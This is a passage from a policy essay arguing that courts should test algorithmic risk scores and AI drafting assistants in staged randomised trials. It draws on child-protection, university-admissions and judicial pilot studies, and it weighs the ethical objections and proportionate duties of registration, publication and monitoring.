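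Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records. Hospitals treat a child whether or not the agency investigated the family, so this outcome avoids the selective labels problem. Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer injury admissions (p = 0.068). They also did better by 0.05 standard deviations on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment (p = 0.046). The share of children with results in the worst 1 percent on the index fell by 60 percent.

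These results are encouraging but fragile. The researchers specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them or the analysis of the worst 1 percent. The result for the worst 1 percent amounts to about 20 fewer children. If each of those 20 did better by 6 standard deviations (well within the range of the worst cases), they would account for the whole average effect. Counting each relevant hospital visit once gives a weaker result (p = 0.10).

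### Better choices without following the score

When the teams had the scores, they chose differently among children with similar scores, but they did not investigate more families or more of the high-scoring children. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had the scores, compared with 6 percent when it did not. Children the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards if the team had seen the scores, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising safe families.

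The teams' notes contain some evidence of how this happened. When workers had the scores, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history, which gave workers more time to consider how the new allegation fitted into it. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the word lists with their explanation in mind, and a team's notes are not a full record of its discussion.

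The scores may also have reduced unequal treatment. Without them, the teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. The gap nearly disappeared when the teams had the scores. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison were as small as 23.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires some allegations to be investigated regardless of the family's history and forbids investigating others. The researchers instead simulated a rule under which the highest-scoring 30 percent would be investigated. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this rule did no better than workers who had the scores, and it would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children.

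### Two scores for the same applicant

A score depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with the person being scored, such as which years of data the developers used. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether such choices affect who gets into a selective American university. They built two models to predict admission, one trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores on a scale from 1 to 10 to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants.

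Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, and did not know which model had produced it. Where the models disagreed, 4.4 percent of applicants got in when the officers saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions hardly depended on which score the officers saw. Their margin of error rules out a rise in admissions of more than about 1 percentage point, but with a base rate of 4 percent, a rise of that size would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. Their breakdown by how far the models disagreed also has the wrong sign for half the cases. With the signs corrected, a higher score raised admissions by 2.4 points when the models were three steps apart and lowered them by 4.3 points at five steps. No plausible way of reading the scores would produce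 that pattern, so it does not undermine their conclusion.

Because every applicant had a score, the experiment cannot show whether having one matters. The officers may have ignored the scores, or used them but treated small differences as meaningless.

### What carries over to judges

The Colorado result does not show that the PSA would work if courts tried it again. The PSA condenses nine facts, most of which Dane County's commissioner could look up himself, while the Colorado tool condensed hundreds. In that respect, the Colorado tool is more like an assistant that summarises a long case file. Social workers in Colorado also discussed each score in a group, and an investigation may do more to prevent harm to a child than cash bail does to prevent a new arrest.

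The result raises a problem for pilots that measure only decisions. A court might reasonably stop a pilot if judges' decisions do not move in the direction it wanted. The Colorado agency's teams investigated no more high-scoring children than before, so under that rule the agency would have stopped using a tool that probably helped. A court should therefore state beforehand how it expects a tool to help. Decisions are the right measure if the aim is for judges to release more low-risk people, but if the aim is to help judges notice what matters in a file, the court also needs to measure whether they choose the right cases.

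The admissions design could help courts test drafting assistants on real cases. A language model can produce different drafts from the same file, so which one a judge sees depends partly on chance. After the judge rules, the court could have the same model write a second draft from the same file. If the first draft had no influence, rulings should match each draft equally often in the files where the two reach opposite outcomes. If rulings instead match the first draft in 65 percent of those files and the second in 35 percent, the first draft's outcome changed about 30 in every 100 of those rulings. The test doesn't require anyone to hide anything from the judge or write a bad draft on purpose.

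### The case for a condition

Measuring a tool's accuracy reveals little about what happens when people use it. Tests of the Colorado tool's accuracy showed that children with high scores faced greater risk, but they could not have shown that teams would make better choices even without investigating more of those children. In Virginia and Dane County, scores changed some decisions without any measured benefit.

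The people harmed by a tool also have no say in choosing it. A company that buys bad software may lose customers, but a defendant cannot take his case to a court with a better tool, and he may not know that there is one. In Colorado, families the agency did not investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them. Complaints are therefore an unreliable way to find out that a tool is causing harm.

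Once a tool is in general use, it is hard to remove. Dane County gave the PSA to everyone four years before it had the trial's final results. The Colorado agency extended its tool to all families when the trial ended in March 2022, although the analysis uses hospital records through June. Both places ran a careful trial but adopted the tool without waiting for the results. Making staged trials a condition of use would require them to wait.

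*Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025) describes other ways courts can become dependent. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's independent expert on judges and lawyers, wrote the report for the General Assembly. She warns that a court may have to keep paying a company or lose access to its own data, and that judges who rely on AI may lose their skill at research and drafting. Some governments told her they had switched off chatbots that too few people used, so withdrawal is possible, but it would be harder with a tool that judges relied on for their daily work.

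Satterthwaite also calls the Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT important. She writes that such studies, run under judicial supervision, could measure the effect on judges' productivity and the quality of their rulings, and "could also reveal unexpected risks or problems". The trial was still running at the time, so she was endorsing the method, not the disputed estimate of extra resolved cases. She recommends that courts run pilots, move cautiously and publish key information about their tools, but not that randomised trials be compulsory. The UN's human rights chief, whom she cites, comes closer to such a requirement by recommending that governments suspend the sale and use of high-risk AI until adequate safeguards exist.

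### Should chance decide how a court treats someone?

A court owes people in the same position the same treatment, and a reason for any difference. In Dane County, for about 13 in every 100 people with a new-arrest score of 5, the last digit of the case number decided whether they had to find money for bail, and no judge could give that as a reason. Consent would not solve the problem, because someone brought from a jail cell to a three-minute hearing cannot freely refuse.

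Defenders of trials can answer that a trial randomises what the judge sees and leaves the decision to the judge. If both ways of deciding are lawful and nobody knows which is better, no one gets treatment that the court knows to be worse. Defenders can also point out that chance already decides a great deal in court, because the rota determines whether a defendant gets a strict or a lenient magistrate. This second argument is weak by itself, since the chance already present in court does not justify adding more.

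Lee and colleagues applied a similar standard. They thought it would be wrong to show officers a deliberately unfavourable score, so they used two models, neither clearly better than the other. They accept that the experiment still had a real consequence for applicants when officers saw the lower of their two scores.

This justification no longer holds if early figures give the court its answer during the trial, for example by showing that one group is spending much longer in jail with no benefit. Someone independent of the court and the tool's maker should therefore review the results as they come in and have the power to stop the trial. Anyone held in jail should also be able to get a prompt second hearing.

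Testing in stages makes the objection less serious, because earlier tests can rule out the worst tools before any defendant is involved. Chris Griffin, a former research director of the Harvard lab that ran the Dane County trial, proposed a similar condition in PBS Wisconsin's *What Effects Do Pretrial Risk Assessments Have On Racial Biases* (2019). He said a tool not yet known to work should be used only if there is enough evidence that it "won't wreak havoc".

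A court system can also randomize by judge, as Mehmood and colleagues did in Pakistan, or by court. Everyone who appears before the same judge then gets the same procedure, rather than one determined by a digit in the file number. Chance still affects litigants through the judge they get, and the trial needs more cases.

### People waiting in jail

About a third of the world's prisoners are awaiting trial, according to Satterthwaite. Brazil has more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment. In Nigeria, a non-profit called Citizens' Gavel is building a tool that reads a paper case file and drafts an opinion on whether the person could be released. The group hopes to cut the time between arrest and release from months to days. If such tools work, each year of testing keeps people in jail who could have gone home and who did not agree to the delay.

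How much this matters depends on how sure the court is that the tool helps. Suppose a tool will be useful for *T* years before something replaces it. A trial takes *t* years and gives the tool to half the cases. Let *q* be the chance that the tool helps, and suppose that if it doesn't, it does as much harm each year as it would otherwise have done good. Compared with adopting the tool at once and never checking, a trial is better when

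(*T* − *t*) × (1 − *q*) > ½ × *t* × (2*q* − 1).

The left side is the harm the court can expect to avoid after the trial by dropping a bad tool. The right side is the benefit that the half without the tool can expect to miss during it. For a tool that would last ten years and a trial that takes two, the trial is better unless the court is more than 90 percent sure that the tool helps. After the results from Virginia and Dane County, nobody should be that sure about a new risk score. (The formula assumes that the trial gets the right answer and that the court acts on it.)

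A tool with a very large benefit needs only a very short trial. Suppose the time from arrest to release has a standard deviation of 60 days and the Nigerian tool cuts it by 50 days. A trial would need only about 23 cases in each group to detect the reduction. Long trials are necessary when the benefit is small, and people then lose less by waiting for the tool.

A trial adds no delay when a court can train only a few judges each month anyway and draws lots for who goes first. Meanwhile, the court can take steps that need no AI, such as sending text reminders or bringing hearings forward. Satterthwaite recommends comparing any AI tool with such simpler measures.

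### Results for a model nobody uses any more

Trials of language models can be out of date by the time the results appear, as the JudgeGPT trial was. A strict trial requirement could leave courts choosing between an approved model that makes more mistakes and a better, untested one. Judges might then use the better one privately, where no one can monitor it.

The formula supports part of this objection. If a tool will last only three years and the trial takes two, adopting the tool at once is better whenever the court is more than 67 percent sure that it helps. If the tool will be obsolete by the time the trial ends, the trial cannot help that tool's users.

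But a court also learns about its judges from a trial, and judges change more slowly than the software. If it finds that judges stop opening the cited documents after a month, or that a short course prevents this, it can use that knowledge with the next model. The admissions experiment offers a way to judge how far old results still apply. If people's decisions barely depend on which of two versions they see, a trial of one is better evidence about the other. Lee and colleagues tested two very similar models, though, so their finding may not extend to newer models that write far more persuasively.

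The objection is weak for fixed risk scores like the PSA. For assistants that change every few months, it makes more sense to require a new test on mock files with each major version and to save live trials for questions that apply across versions, such as whether judges should see a draft before they have formed a view.

### What trials cannot count

If a tool must pass a staged trial before courts can use it, developers will design it to do well on whatever the trial counts. Rearrests and resolved cases are easy to count, but neither is the same as justice. A defendant may care whether the judge understood him and gave a reason he could accept. In a 2025 decision that Satterthwaite quotes, Pakistan's Supreme Court tied the legitimacy of courts to the belief that a fellow human has listened and understood.

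Researchers can measure some of what matters with more effort. They can ask defendants whether they understood the decision, or have lawyers grade the reasons in a ruling without telling them whether AI helped. They can also look beyond the court's own records. In Colorado, the number of new reports about the same children fell by only about 5 percent, which could easily be due to chance. If the agency had relied on that figure, it would have missed the improvement in the hospital data.

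Other effects would take too long to appear in any trial of reasonable length. Judges told Satterthwaite they feared that the law would stagnate if rulings came to follow patterns in old ones, and that might take decades to notice. A good trial result should therefore be necessary but not sufficient for using a tool. A tool that increases jail time for no benefit should fail, but supporters of a tool that passes should still have to answer the objections that the trial did not test. Refusing to run trials would not protect these values either. Without them, most of the courts now trying out AI assistants would have only users' own estimates of the minutes saved.

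### Tools that should not be used at all

In July 2018, nearly 120 organisations signed a statement against pretrial risk assessment. According to PBS Wisconsin, they argued that the tools can reinforce racial inequality because the criminal records used to calculate the scores reflect unequal policing. Monique Dixon of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights law organisation, called the algorithms a "tool of oppression".

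People who hold this view think trials address the wrong question. Testing whether a tool works presupposes that a court may detain people for what others with similar records have done. A good result then serves as official approval. Lee and colleagues cite work by Ben Green showing that governments have repeatedly used the promise of human oversight to justify algorithms without fixing their problems. A rule that every tool must pass a trial could be used in the same way.

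Trials can test some of the critics' factual claims, such as whether showing judges a score widens racial gaps. Dane County's trial found no significant difference in either direction. Sharad Goel, then at Stanford, told PBS Wisconsin that the tools should be compared with judges, who have biases of their own, and that the tools are probably less biased. But many critics want courts to detain far fewer people, whether a judge or a tool predicts the risk, and a trial that compares judges with and without a score under the same bail law does not test that option. A fairer trial would include a third group, in which courts release most people with a text reminder and an offer of transport to court.

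If it is morally wrong to jail someone because of a statistical prediction, no trial result can make it right. Satterthwaite praises the Pakistani trial, but says in the same report that courts should never use predictive analytics as a basis for detention. These views are consistent because the trial tested an assistant that helps judges work, not a tool for deciding whom to detain.

Before anyone tests a kind of tool, legislators or senior judges have to decide whether it is permissible, and they should hear from people who have been defendants. A trial should begin only if they decide that it is, and whoever announces the results should say what question the trial answered. These steps lower the risk that a trial will make a bad tool respectable, but they can't remove that risk.

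### Which duty for which risk

A compulsory trial is the heaviest duty a court could face, and lighter ones would suit many tools better.

Registration means publishing which tool and version a court uses, in which cases and for what purpose. It costs almost nothing, and without it nobody outside the court can study the tool or challenge its use. Requiring registration is reasonable for any tool that affects a case. If a court runs a trial, it should also register the main outcome before the trial starts. The Colorado index is in doubt partly because the researchers decided how to combine the outcomes after their trial had started.

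A duty to publish all results stops courts and vendors from reporting only the favorable ones. It also lets people find mistakes. Grimon and Mills withdrew two findings from earlier drafts that might have remained in an internal report to the agency. One, a highly significant combined reduction in inequality between groups, came from misusing a statistical command. The other came from including 544 children whose teams had never opened the tool.

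Monitoring catches broken data and falling use, but without a comparison group it seldom shows whether a tool helps. Monitoring is enough when people can see and correct mistakes quickly. The heavier duties apply when a mistake is serious, hard to notice and hard to undo. Each row of the table except the last adds to the duties in the rows above it.

| Use of the tool | Duty | Why |
|---|---|---|
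| Scheduling and transcription | Registration and monitoring | Staff can check a transcript against the recording |
| Research and summaries when both sides have lawyers | Published tests on mock files | Lawyers can spot many of the errors |
| Drafts when a side has no lawyer or no hearing follows | Randomised pilot before general use | Nobody else may ever see the error |
| Scores or advice on bail or sentencing | Rollout that continues only if results stay within set limits | People lose their liberty, and wrongful detention leaves no trace |
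| Detention on the basis of a prediction | Decision on whether to allow it at all | A trial cannot settle a moral objection |

By this standard, Los Angeles could test a tool that helps with research on civil motions under fairly light requirements, but it would need to run a randomised pilot before using the same tool to draft rejections of prisoners' petitions.

Not every court should have to run a trial. The Colorado tool cost about $280,000 over two years, and a small county could easily spend more on testing a tool than on buying it. A small trial may also be inconclusive. Grimon and Mills describe a trial of a similar child protection tool elsewhere that was disrupted by the pandemic and too small to detect effects on children. It would be better for a state to run one large trial for each kind of tool. Individual courts could then check the tool on their own past cases and monitor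 it.

Who imposes the condition also matters. Satterthwaite argues that judges must decide which AI tools they use, because a government that controls the tools could influence the rulings. She notes that AI tools in China already monitor judges' decisions and encourage them to conform. A justice ministry with the power to approve judges' tools could favor the ones that suit it. A council of judges could set the condition instead, and outside researchers could run the trials and publish the results even if the council dislikes them.
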